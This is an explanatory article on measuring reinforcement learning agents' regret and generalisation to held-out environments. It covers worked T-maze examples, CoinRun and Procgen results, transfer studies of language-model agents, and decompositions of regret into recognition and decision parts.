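# Regret and generalisation to unseen environments in reinforcement learning agents

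## Return, regret and held-out environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. An agent that does well in its training environments may score badly in a new one for several reasons. The new environment may be harder, or the agent may have misread what it saw, stopped searching too early, or learned to pursue something other than what its designers intended. Regret is the amount by which an agent's score falls short of what a better-placed policy would have scored in the same environment. It can help distinguish between these explanations if "better-placed" is defined carefully.

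### One maze, then many

At each step, the agent observes something of its environment and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it has observed. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, and the return is the total reward collected during the episode, often with later rewards discounted. Under discounting, a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this amounts to assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

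An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, five steps below the junction. Each arm is ten steps long, and at the end of one is an exit that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The episode also ends after 100 steps, with no reward. The agent can tell which square it is on and whether the exit is there, but it cannot see down the arms. The shortest route to the exit takes 15 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the best possible return is 0.86. An agent that tries the wrong arm first needs 35 steps and earns 0.70.

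A single maze is a poor test of generalisation because an agent could pass it by memorising the route. Researchers therefore use families of environments that share rules, and call each environment a level. The formal model of such a family is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The contextual version adds a context, a variable that stays fixed within an episode but can change between episodes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares the context to the random seed from which a video game builds a level. It also gives a medical example in which each patient is a context. Patients respond differently to the same treatment, so an agent that treats new patients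 has to generalise to new contexts. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context.

To test generalisation, researchers train the agent on some levels and hold out others for testing. The survey covers the strict, "zero-shot" version, in which the agent gets no further training and no data from the test levels beforehand. An agent with a memory can still adapt within an episode.

Suppose that the T-mazes have walls of many colours and that, by accident, every training level has its exit on the left. The agent learns one fixed move for each square, which takes it up the stem, left at the junction and on to the end. This earns 0.86 in training, the maximum possible. The held-out levels have new colours, and half of them have the exit on the right. In those levels, the agent walks to the left end and stays there until time runs out. Its average return across all held-out levels is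 0.43.

### Regret in one level

The regret of a policy π in a level is

regret(π, level) = V*(level) − V(π, level)

where V(π, level) is the policy's expected return in that level, averaged over whatever chance there is in the environment and in the policy, and V*(level) is the highest expected return that any policy could get there. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use this definition. The agent that always turns left has regret 0 where the exit is on the left and 0.86 where it is on the right. Both terms refer to the same level, so a hopeless level counts against nobody: brick up both arms and V* drops to 0, and every policy's regret drops to 0 with it.

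Regret subtracts the agent's return from that of a reference policy, which by default is the best possible policy for the level. Murphy's version instead uses knowledge of the true environment to pick the best policy from a chosen class, and the choice of class matters a great deal.

For a maze this small, a short search program finds V* exactly. In most environments of interest nobody knows the best policy, which is why *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes exact regret as generally intractable. Researchers then need a substitute for V*. In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) train a second policy directly in the test environment and use its return there as the benchmark. This lets them estimate generalisation regret, which is the best achievable return in the test environment minus the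 return there of a policy trained elsewhere. The method is less useful for measuring regret in the training environment, where the best available policy is usually the one under study and the estimate would be zero. If the second policy falls short of the best achievable return, the method also underestimates the agent's regret.

*Frontier Learning* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, approximates regret with much less computation. The model attempts a problem several times. If at least one attempt succeeds, the problem counts as solvable, and its regret is 1 minus the success rate, so two successes in eight attempts give 0.75. If every attempt fails, the regret is 0. This makes sense for choosing practice problems, because a model that never succeeds at a problem gets no signal to learn from it. It would be useless for evaluating an agent on held-out levels, because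 an agent that always failed would score the same as one that always succeeded.

### Regret after learning and regret while learning

A policy that no longer changes has one regret per level, its expected shortfall in a test episode. An agent that is still learning has a shortfall in every episode it plays, and these add up to its cumulative regret. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, worked out how the two are related in the multi-armed bandit, a bare choice among several options ("arms", as on slot machines) with unknown average payoffs. The learner tries arms for n rounds and then recommends one. Write μ* for the average payoff of the best arm. Then

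cumulative regret = the sum, over all n rounds, of μ* − (average payoff of the arm tried)

simple regret = μ* − (average payoff of the arm recommended at the end)

In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every wrong choice harms a patient, so cumulative regret is the relevant measure. A cosmetics firm that tests its creams before selling any cares only about the one it finally sells, so the relevant measure is simple regret. If three creams have average scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the firm tests each a hundred times, its cumulative regret is 100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.3 = 50, but its simple regret is 0 if it then sells the first cream.

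It would be natural to expect a learner that is good by one measure to be good by the other. Bubeck and colleagues proved something close to the opposite for three or more arms with yes-or-no payoffs. If a learner guarantees an expected cumulative regret of at most a constant times ε(n), whatever the payoffs, then for some ordering of the arms its expected simple regret is at least

(Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n))

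where Δ is the difference between the best arm and the runner-up and D is a constant. The slowest growth that cumulative regret can have is logarithmic. Put ε(n) = ln n into the formula and the bound becomes a power of n, whereas trying every arm equally often makes simple regret shrink exponentially. The reason is not mysterious. A learner that keeps its cumulative regret low hardly ever tries the arms that look bad, and an arm with few trials may look bad through nothing but bad luck. (The result is about the long run. For small or moderate n, strategies built for low cumulative regret can still recommend better arms, as the same paper shows.)

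Work on held-out environments uses both measures. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) evaluates learning algorithms on 20 held-out environments with eight states and two actions each, and plots cumulative regret over 5,000 episodes. Those algorithms learn inside the held-out environment, so their regret includes the mistakes they make while learning. The agent in the T-maze had finished learning before it saw a held-out level, so its regret of 0.43 would be hardly comparable to a regret of 0.43 on such a plot.

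### Averages and worst cases

A family of levels yields one regret per level, commonly summarised as an average or a worst case. The average requires a distribution, which is an assumption about how often each level occurs. The worst case is the largest regret in the family. For the agent that always turns left, the average is 0.43 when half of the exits are on the right, and less than 0.01 when one exit in a hundred is. The worst case is 0.86 either way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues base their argument on this difference, because a fault that appears only in rare levels barely changes the average on which ordinary training relies.

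On a fixed distribution of levels, average regret and average return rank policies identically because the average of V*, the optimal return, does not depend on the policy being evaluated. Worst-case regret and worst-case return can rank policies differently. The level with the lowest return may be one where no policy could have done much better, while the level with the highest regret is always one where the agent could have achieved a higher return.

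A policy that tries the left arm first and turns back if it finds nothing has a regret of 0 in levels with the exit on the left and 0.16 in the others. A policy that tosses a coin at the junction, and turns back if the coin was wrong, has an expected regret of 0.08 in every level. If the exits are evenly split, both policies average 0.08 and both are Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher expected return given the remaining uncertainty about the level. Only the coin-tossing policy also minimises the largest regret, which is the aim of minimax regret. This is a reason to prefer it only for someone unsure that the split is even, because its expected regret is 0.08 whatever the split.

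### The generalisation gap

Research papers often report a different number, the generalisation gap, which is return on training levels minus return on held-out levels. The agent that always turns left has a gap of 0.86 − 0.43 = 0.43, the same as its average regret on the held-out levels. In general the two numbers differ, sometimes by a lot. Here are two more agents, in a family of levels where the best possible average return on the held-out levels is 0.7.

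| | Return in training | Return on held-out levels | Best possible on held-out levels | Generalisation gap | Regret on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always turns left | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Agent acting at random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

Agent A is nearly optimal on those levels and the random agent performs very badly, so agent A has much lower regret. The gap ranks them the other way and scores the random agent as generalising perfectly. Kirk and colleagues warn that a random policy is likely to have a gap of 0.

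A line of algebra accounts for the disagreement. Return is V* minus regret, in training and in testing alike, so

gap = [best return in training − best return in testing] + [regret in testing − regret in training]

If the best possible return is 0.9 on the training levels and 0.7 on the held-out levels, then 0.2 of Agent A's 0.3 gap comes from the held-out levels being harder, and the other 0.1 comes from the agent's higher regret on them. The random agent scores the same on both sets, so its regret falls from 0.7 in training to 0.5 in testing only because the best possible return is 0.2 lower.

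The gap is still useful. It can be calculated without knowing V*, and Kirk and colleagues make a case for preferring an algorithm with a lower test score but a much smaller gap, because its training results better predict its results in use. They recommend the gap as a supplement to performance on held-out levels, which seems right. But the gap only compares an agent's held-out performance with its own training performance, so an agent that does badly on both can have a small gap.

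### Splitting regret

A total regret of 0.43 gives the size of the failure and no cause. To look for a cause, put a third policy between the best one and the agent. For any reference policy, written ref,

V* − V(π) = [V* − V(ref)] + [V(ref) − V(π)]

The identity always holds because V(ref) is added once and subtracted once. As long as the reference policy's return lies between the other two returns, both brackets are zero or more and can be read as shares of the whole. The size and meaning of each share depend on which reference policy is chosen.

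In the held-out T-mazes, the best policy that cannot see where the exit is tries one arm, turns back if necessary, and earns 0.78 on average. Using this policy as a reference splits the agent's regret of 0.43 into two parts. The first, 0.08, is what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call irreducible regret. The best policy for each level heads straight for the exit, but no one policy can do that in every level without knowing which level it is in. The other 0.35 arises because the agent stands at the dead end instead of turning round, which seems to be a failing of the agent's policy.

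The reference can instead be the best policy that, like the agent's, makes one fixed move on each square. No such policy can turn back, because it would have to go left on a square on the way out and right on the same square on the way home. The best of these policies earns 0.43, the same as the agent, so the agent did as well as its design allows. The second bracket is therefore 0, and all the regret is in the first.

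The two regrets support opposite conclusions about the same agent in the same levels. An engineer who saw only the 0.35 might try to fix the training, which would not help, because no amount of training gives a memory to an agent built without one. Using both reference policies together separates the causes of the regret here. The returns are 0.86, 0.78, 0.43 and 0.43, so 0.08 of the regret comes from the hidden exit, 0.35 from the lack of memory, and none from the choice of moves. The engineer could not have told from the 0.35 alone that the second reference was missing.

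Published methods for separating sources of error have the same form. Hüyük and colleagues keep the part of the agent that processes images and pair it with the best possible choice of actions, which separates errors in interpreting images from errors in choosing actions. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference that makes perfect use of whatever the agent has found out so far. This separates the agent's failure to find information from its failure to use what it has found.

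### Exploration and active learning

That last separation rests on the old distinction between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation is acting to collect the most reward given what is already known, while exploration is acting to gain information at the expense of some immediate reward. Suppose the agent plays many episodes in one T-maze, knows of an exit on the left with a reward of 1, and has never been to the right, where there may be a second exit with a reward of 3. If the right arm is empty, going to look lowers the agent's return by 0.16, because it walks 35 steps instead of 15. If the exit is there, the agent earns 2.58 in that episode and in every later one. An agent that finds the arm empty gets a return of only 0.70 for that episode, but going to look may still have been a good decision, which is why Grams and colleagues object to judging exploration by return.

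Exploration of this kind is a form of active learning. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, define the term broadly as any situation in which an agent looks for data instead of waiting for it. They exclude data from random movements or from a path set in advance. For an agent that has to cope with a family of levels, the choices are actions, training levels and feedback.

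The agent is choosing actions when it walks down the right arm to see what is there. Its route determines which parts of the maze it will have observed.

The training program, rather than the agent, usually chooses the levels. Kirk and colleagues include a formal version in which the learner may change how often each training level appears but may not go outside the training set. If every training maze has its exit on the left, changing those frequencies will not teach the agent to look right. But if one maze in a hundred has its exit on the right, a program that detects the regret of 0.86 there can present that maze more often. *Frontier Learning* does roughly this for language models, ranking levels by estimated regret plus a bonus for levels that the model has not practised recently.

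Feedback is the oldest of the three subjects. In classical active learning, a program requests labels from a person or another source for the unlabelled examples it expects to learn most from. A reinforcement learning agent may similarly incur a penalty for observing its reward or requesting advice. Regret sets an upper limit on the penalty it should accept. In the T-maze with evenly split exits, a truthful tip about whether to go left or right raises the best achievable average from 0.78 to 0.86, so it is worth up to 0.08 per episode, which is the irreducible regret. The tip is worth nothing to the agent that always turns left, because no answer would change its behaviour.

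## CoinRun, Procgen and text environments: measuring the drop on unseen levels

Researchers long and commonly tested reinforcement learning agents on the same levels used for training, which rewards memorisation. Experiments with the game CoinRun showed how many training levels an agent needs before it does about as well on held-out levels as on the training ones.

### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a simple platform game, for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle or a monster kills the character, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number called the seed. It first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles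 appear. The same seed always produces the same level, so researchers can easily count the training levels and keep others out of training.

The team trained nine agents. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode. All of them trained for 256 million steps. An episode lasted about 100 steps on average, according to the announcement, OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which makes over 2 million episodes. An agent with 100 levels therefore played each one more than 20,000 times. The team ran the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets, and did so for two neural networks: a small one with three convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) and a deeper one from an earlier system called IMPALA. These are some of the results, as percentages of levels solved:

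| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, held-out | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks have a generalisation gap of about 33 points. The deeper network's gap falls below 2 points with 4,000 levels, while the small network needs 16,000. But about a third of the reduction in the small network's gap comes from worse performance on its training levels. The deeper network's results show that at least 98% of levels can be solved, so the small network's regret with 16,000 levels is still at least 10 points, although its gap has almost disappeared.

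Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried other ways of improving the held-out score. A network larger than the IMPALA one did better still, with diminishing returns beyond that. Standard techniques against memorisation also helped. Penalising large weights in the network (L2 regularisation) and randomly switching off parts of it during training (dropout) both narrowed the gap, though dropout narrowed it by less. Covering random rectangles of the image with random colours (a form of data augmentation) and rescaling the signals inside the network (batch normalisation) helped too. Randomness in the agent's actions during training helped most. Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the weight penalty was only slightly better than using one of them. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a hint that all three treat much the same underlying problem.

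The number of training levels needed to close the gap depends heavily on the game. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine squares around it, the deeper network with an added memory still had a gap of 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes, and the gap closed only at around 128,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins per level, increasing the number of training levels from 1,600 to unlimited raised the average score on the *training* levels from 10.4 to 16.0, probably because a larger set contains more easy levels, where the agent can learn skills it needs for the hard ones.

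Each episode in these experiments used a level drawn at random from the training set, which is the simplest form of domain randomisation. The CoinRun paper mentions that adjusting the difficulty to the agent's current skill would make training more efficient, but leaves this out for simplicity, so the numbers above were obtained without active learning.

### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, because one game is a narrow basis for conclusions about generalisation. The games include CoinRun, a maze, a heist with coloured keys and locks, and several shooting games. They all use the same 15 actions and the same format of small colour images, and generate their levels from seeds. In the easy version, which needs less compute and which many later researchers adopted, an agent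 trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. In the hard version, it trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. Both versions test the agent on the full distribution of levels.

Scores in different games are not comparable as they stand, so Procgen rescales them:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Normalised return is (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min), where R is the agent's average return, R_min is the return of an agent trained with its view of the game blanked out, and R_max is the best achievable return or an estimate of it. In the hard version of the maze game, R_min is 4 and R_max is 10, so an agent that averages 7 has a normalised return of 0.5. Subtracting the normalised return from 1 gives regret as a share of the gap between R_min and R_max. For two games whose best practical return was unknown, R_max is the score of an agent trained for 8 billion steps, 40 times the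 usual amount.

Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in these games. In a few games the gap was small with far fewer levels, but only because the agents did poorly on both training and test levels. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only after completing each one. In most games they learned to complete the first several levels, but testing them with the levels in a shuffled order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

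The variety of training levels also affects exploration. In eight of the games, the team trained an agent on a single hard level. After 200 million steps, the average return was 0 in all eight, because an agent acting at random in such a level almost never finds a reward. An agent trained on many levels also encounters easy ones, where it can find rewards to learn from.

### Interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation

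A seed determines everything about a level, from the layout to the colours, so researchers can control little beyond the number of seeds they train on. Kirk and colleagues therefore consider such benchmarks too imprecise for studying particular kinds of generalisation. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so testing on held-out seeds can't show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or just running to the right.

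The survey recommends environments in which the researcher can set some factors directly. Its example is a simulation with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Three kinds of test are then possible:

| Test | Example | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | friction 0.7, gravity 1 | inside the region that training covered |
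| New combination | friction 0.5, gravity 0.5 | each value familiar, the pair new |
| Extrapolation | friction 1.1, gravity 1.5 | outside the range of training |

Suppose an agent trains on T-mazes in which the exit is always on the left in red mazes and on the right in blue ones, and it learns to go by colour. A maze whose shade of red lies between two familiar shades is an interpolation. The agent walks straight to the exit, so its regret is 0, but this shows only that it hasn't merely memorised a list of levels. A red maze with its exit on the right is a new combination. If the agent stands at the left end until time runs out, its regret is 0.86, which shows that it has linked colour and exit position even though they can vary separately. A green maze is an extrapolation, and nothing in training determines what the agent will do there.

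Failure at extrapolation is therefore weak evidence that a training method is bad. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard method to cope with entirely new values. They think doing so would take something more, such as prior knowledge or the ability to adapt during the test.

### Language models in unfamiliar environments

Language models already have a lot of knowledge from the text they were trained on. Researchers now train them further with reinforcement learning to act as agents that shop, search or use software, and in 2026 several groups measured how well this training carries over to unseen environments.

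*CrossEnv* (2026) comes closest to the survey's tests. Its tasks combine several software environments, and the evaluation includes combinations absent from training. Training raised success on these for all three model sizes tested. The paper also tests extrapolation with tasks that took 16 to 18 or 24 to 28 tool calls, compared with at most 14 in training. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved on both sets with training, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion, declined on longer tasks late in training.

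A harder test is to change the whole environment. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used five text environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a small grid world). They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The table shows how much each model's score, out of 100, changed after this training.

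| Trained on | 3B, same environment | 3B, average of other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, average of other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training added 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model in the environment they were trained on, but little more than 3 points in other environments. Skills carried over well within an environment. For example, the 7B model, trained only on the easy WebShop tasks, went from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones.

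The worst result is that of the 7B model trained on BabyAI, whose WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. That one fall accounts for the whole of its negative average, since its average change in the other three environments was slightly positive. A model of the same size trained on WebShop itself scored 86.50, and using it as the reference policy puts the fall in proportion:

86.50 − 10.25 = (86.50 − 28.59) + (28.59 − 10.25) = 57.91 + 18.34

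The BabyAI-trained model has an estimated regret of about 76 points in WebShop. Without the BabyAI training, its regret would have been 58 points, so the training added 18.

Xi and colleagues attribute the 18 to the agent's dependence on a list of valid actions, which BabyAI provides at every step and WebShop does not. This explanation is plausible but must be incomplete, because the 3B model had the same training with the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The team also had another language model sort the agents' errors into eight types. In WebShop, inconsistent memory accounted for 4.3% of the failures of agents trained there and 21.9% of the failures of agents trained elsewhere. This breakdown describes the failure better than a score does, but it doesn't show what in the training caused it.

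The choice and order of training environments also mattered. The 7B model scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft after training on BabyAI and then SearchQA than after training in the reverse order. The team had fixed these orders in advance, so this was not active learning, but the result suggests that choosing environments according to the agent's progress could help.

### Gains in one study, losses in another

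Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment with less encouraging results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one of four environments and tested it on the other three. Two of the four, WebShop and ALFWorld, also appear in the study by Xi and colleagues. The others are Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The table below gives changes in success rate in percentage points, averaged over late-training checkpoints and three runs. Its last two columns describe the training environment.

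| Trained on | Change there | Average change in other three | Characters per observation | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |

All twelve of the held-out scores behind these averages fell. (One is uncertain: the paper gives the ALFWorld-trained model's success on WebShop as 30.5% in most places and 17.8% in another. ALFWorld comes last either way.)

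Xi and colleagues found mostly small gains, while Liu and colleagues found only losses. The models and training methods differ, but the starting points probably matter too. The Llama model could hardly do anything in WebShop or SciWorld at first, so Liu and colleagues first trained it to imitate examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The model had therefore already seen those three environments, even though they were held out of the reinforcement learning, and a drop in score there is partly forgetting. Sokoban was the only environment missing from the imitation training. A second version of the model, which skipped the imitation training and started with only a little reinforcement learning on WebShop, did slightly better on Sokoban after training in other environments.

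Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that protect the agent's other skills, and settled on how much text the agent has to read at each step and how long its plans have to be. The table fits this, since ALFWorld has the shortest observations and WebShop the shortest tasks. Realism did not seem to matter, as the abstract Sokoban did better than the household chores of ALFWorld. Four environments are very few for a claim about two properties, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Another possible explanation is that the more agents gain in the environment they train on, the more they lose in others. Longer training on Sokoban is evidence against this, because the gain there rose to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's, while the average loss elsewhere was 4.7, still less than ALFWorld's.

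A better test is to change one property and leave the rest alone. Adding irrelevant remarks to the observations in half of the training episodes, for example that a wall is blue, raised total success in the held-out environments by 7% for the model trained on ALFWorld, 33% for WebShop and 6% for Sokoban. But in the second version of the model, the added text lowered success on Sokoban after training on either of the other two environments.

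The largest effect came from training the second version on ALFWorld without having it write out its reasoning before each action. Its success in ALFWorld rose from 73% to 77%, but its success in WebShop fell from 15.2% to 0.8%. Choosing a model by its ALFWorld success alone would therefore have favoured the one that did worse in WebShop.

Other studies from 2026 report gains in unseen environments. In *LatentGym* (2026), models trained on three environments collected on average 14% more reward in a fourth than the untrained model did. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an environment will respond instead of acting in it. Training on command-line sessions alone raised the model's score by 14.2 points on command-line environments and by 5.0 to 11.8 points on three other kinds. Knowledge of how environments respond may carry over more easily than habits of action, but the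 two kinds of score are too different to compare directly.

### Certificates in place of success counts

All of these studies count successes or average scores, which takes many episodes. Each CoinRun percentage comes from 10,000 episodes per agent, enough to estimate that agent's success rate to within about one percentage point. Rare failures are harder to rule out. If an agent solves all of 300 randomly drawn levels, one can be 95% confident only that it fails on at most about 1% of levels. A count of failures also does not show at which step an agent went wrong.

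Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose a different measure for tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. The tasks must form a series, each differing from the last by a fixed rule. In one series a car has to drive round an obstacle, and its start and goal both shift one unit to the left from each task to the next. A planning program supplies demonstrations for the first few tasks. The certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state in every task, roughly the distance still to go, and it has to meet four conditions:

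- It is zero or more in every safe state along a demonstration.
- It falls by at least a fixed amount at each step of a demonstration until the goal.
- It is lower in each task than in the one before.
- It is negative in every unsafe state.

If such a function exists, every demonstration reaches its goal safely. Suppose the function's value starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 per step. The value cannot drop below zero before the goal, so the demonstration must reach the goal within 20 steps. It also cannot pass through an unsafe state, because the value there would be negative.

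A neural network learns an approximate certificate from the demonstrations. The evaluators then run an agent on later tasks in the series and count the states in which it violates a condition. For the car, they used 5 tasks to train the certificate and 15 unseen ones to test the agents. Across several simulated cars and robot arms, the algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Most algorithms did badly when there were obstacles, and some violated a condition in more than 90% of states.

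The method's advantage is that it identifies particular states where something went wrong. It offers less of a guarantee than the word "certificate" suggests, because the theorem covers the demonstrations and does not extend to a new agent on a new task, where the certificate is itself a neural network working outside its training data. Evaluators still have to run the agent on unseen tasks. The method also has demanding requirements: a deterministic environment, collisions that end the episode, good demonstrations, and tasks that come in a natural order. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that suitable demonstrations may not be available in complex environments.

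Agents that have to explore pose a further difficulty. The number depends only on the state and the task, so an agent that returns to a square it has already visited cannot have lowered the number at every step in between. In the T-maze, an agent that looked down one arm, found nothing and turned back would incur violations even though it behaved sensibly.

### Heating unfamiliar buildings

A simpler way to learn more from a held-out test is to estimate generalisation regret as Hüyük and colleagues did, by training a second policy in the test environment. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, includes an experiment of this kind. Its 6,000 simulated buildings range from houses to medium-sized offices. Between training and testing, the benchmark can change the target temperatures, the physics of the building,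 the equipment that the agent controls, or the type of building.

The team trained a specialist agent on each of 100 test houses and compared it with a general agent trained on many other houses. The specialists were clearly better in the median house and performed consistently across all 100. The general agent usually kept the temperature near its target but failed badly in a few houses, and an average could easily hide those failures.

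A third agent had the same varied training as the general agent but also received a few facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction. It did better than the general agent but worse than the specialists. Part of the general agent's regret therefore came from lacking information about the type of house, and more training on the same observations might not have removed that part.

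## Key-and-door mazes and Pong: separating misread images from badly chosen actions

The specialist agents trained for each test house showed how much regret the general agent had there, but not which part of that agent caused it. Hüyük and colleagues retrain an agent in two stages, which can show whether it misread its images or chose its actions badly.

An agent that works from images usually has two parts. An encoder turns each image into a much shorter list of numbers, called the representation, and a decision policy uses the representation to choose an action. Training normally adjusts both parts together, so a low score does not show which part is at fault.

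### Recognition regret and decision regret

Write ρ₀ for the agent's encoder, π₀ for its decision policy, and V(ρ, π) for the expected return of an encoder ρ paired with a decision policy π. Then

recognition regret = (max over ρ and π) V(ρ, π) − (max over π) V(ρ₀, π)

decision regret = (max over π) V(ρ₀, π) − V(ρ₀, π₀)

Recognition regret is the gap in return between the optimal policy and a reference policy, which pairs the agent's own encoder with the best possible decision policy. Decision regret is the gap between that reference policy and the agent, so the two add up to the agent's ordinary regret. An encoder may also carry over information from earlier images, so forgetting counts as a recognition error even when the agent reads the current image correctly.

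Hüyük and colleagues illustrate this with an environment of three states, 0, 1 and 2. Only state 2 gives a reward, which is 1 per visit. Action 1 leads from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0. Action 0 leads from 2 to 1, and from 0 or 1 to 0. An agent that starts in state 0 does best by going to 2 and then alternating between 1 and 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, this earns 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 4.263.

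The agent sees a noisy picture of the state's number. Its encoder reads the number correctly except that, with probability δ = 0.1, it outputs one of the three numbers at random. In states 0 and 1 the right action is 1, and only a reading of "2" leads to the wrong one, so the agent errs with probability δ/3. In state 2, two of the three readings are harmful, so the probability is 2δ/3. The expected returns from the three states are therefore

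v₀ = 0.9 · [(δ/3) · v₀ + (1 − δ/3) · v₁]

v₁ = 0.9 · [(δ/3) · v₀ + (1 − δ/3) · v₂]

v₂ = 1 + 0.9 · [(2δ/3) · v₀ + (1 − 2δ/3) · v₁]

The solution has v₀ = 3.992. The decision policy is the best one for this encoder, so the recognition regret is 4.263 − 3.992 = 0.271.

If the decision policy is also faulty and takes a random action with probability 0.1, half of those actions are wrong, which adds δ/2 to each error rate. The return falls to 3.680, and the decision regret is 3.992 − 3.680 = 0.312. (The printed equation for v₁ has a sign error here. It gives 1 − δ/3 + δ/2 instead of 1 − δ/3 − δ/2, but the solution is correct.) Adding the error rates also counts some errors twice, because a random action sometimes corrects a misreading. Allowing for this gives a return of 3.705 and a decision regret of 0.287.

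The order of the split also matters. Pairing the faulty decision policy with a perfect encoder gives a return of 3.941, which would attribute 0.322 of the regret to the decisions and only 0.236 to the encoder. Measuring the encoder's share first is still the better choice for neural networks, because a flexible enough encoder could work out the best action by itself, and the decision policy would only have to pass it on.

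The two kinds of regret responded as expected when Hüyük and colleagues deliberately disrupted agents in two image-based tasks, a maze and the Atari game Pong. Forcing the agents to take occasional random actions produced mostly decision regret, while blanking out random parts of the image produced almost entirely recognition regret.

*TTSE* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a decomposition of the same form for language-model agents that keep written notes, some about how the environment works and some about what to do in it. Its reference policy is told the environment's hidden condition, whereas the best pair in the image-based version has only the images. In the T-maze with evenly split exits, *TTSE*'s definition would therefore count the 0.08 that comes from not seeing the exit as part of representation regret. With the whole family of mazes treated as one environment, the image-based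 definition would not count it as regret.

### Retraining one part, then both

To split generalisation regret, Hüyük and colleagues add a half-retrained agent to the comparison between the original agent and one trained in the test environment. All three returns come from the test environment:

- A: the return of the agent as it came out of training
- B: the return after training a new decision policy there, with the old encoder frozen
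- C: the return after training both parts there

B − A estimates the decision part of the generalisation regret, C − B estimates the recognition part, and C − A is the total. The generalisation gap cannot be split this way because it compares returns from two different environments, with no half-retrained agent to provide an intermediate return.

### The mazes

Each maze is a three-by-three grid. A wall separates the agent from its goal, and the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door at the north end, centre or south end of the wall. In training, a north door and its key are always red, a central pair is green and a southern pair is blue. An agent can therefore solve every training maze by colour alone, but in testing everything is grey.

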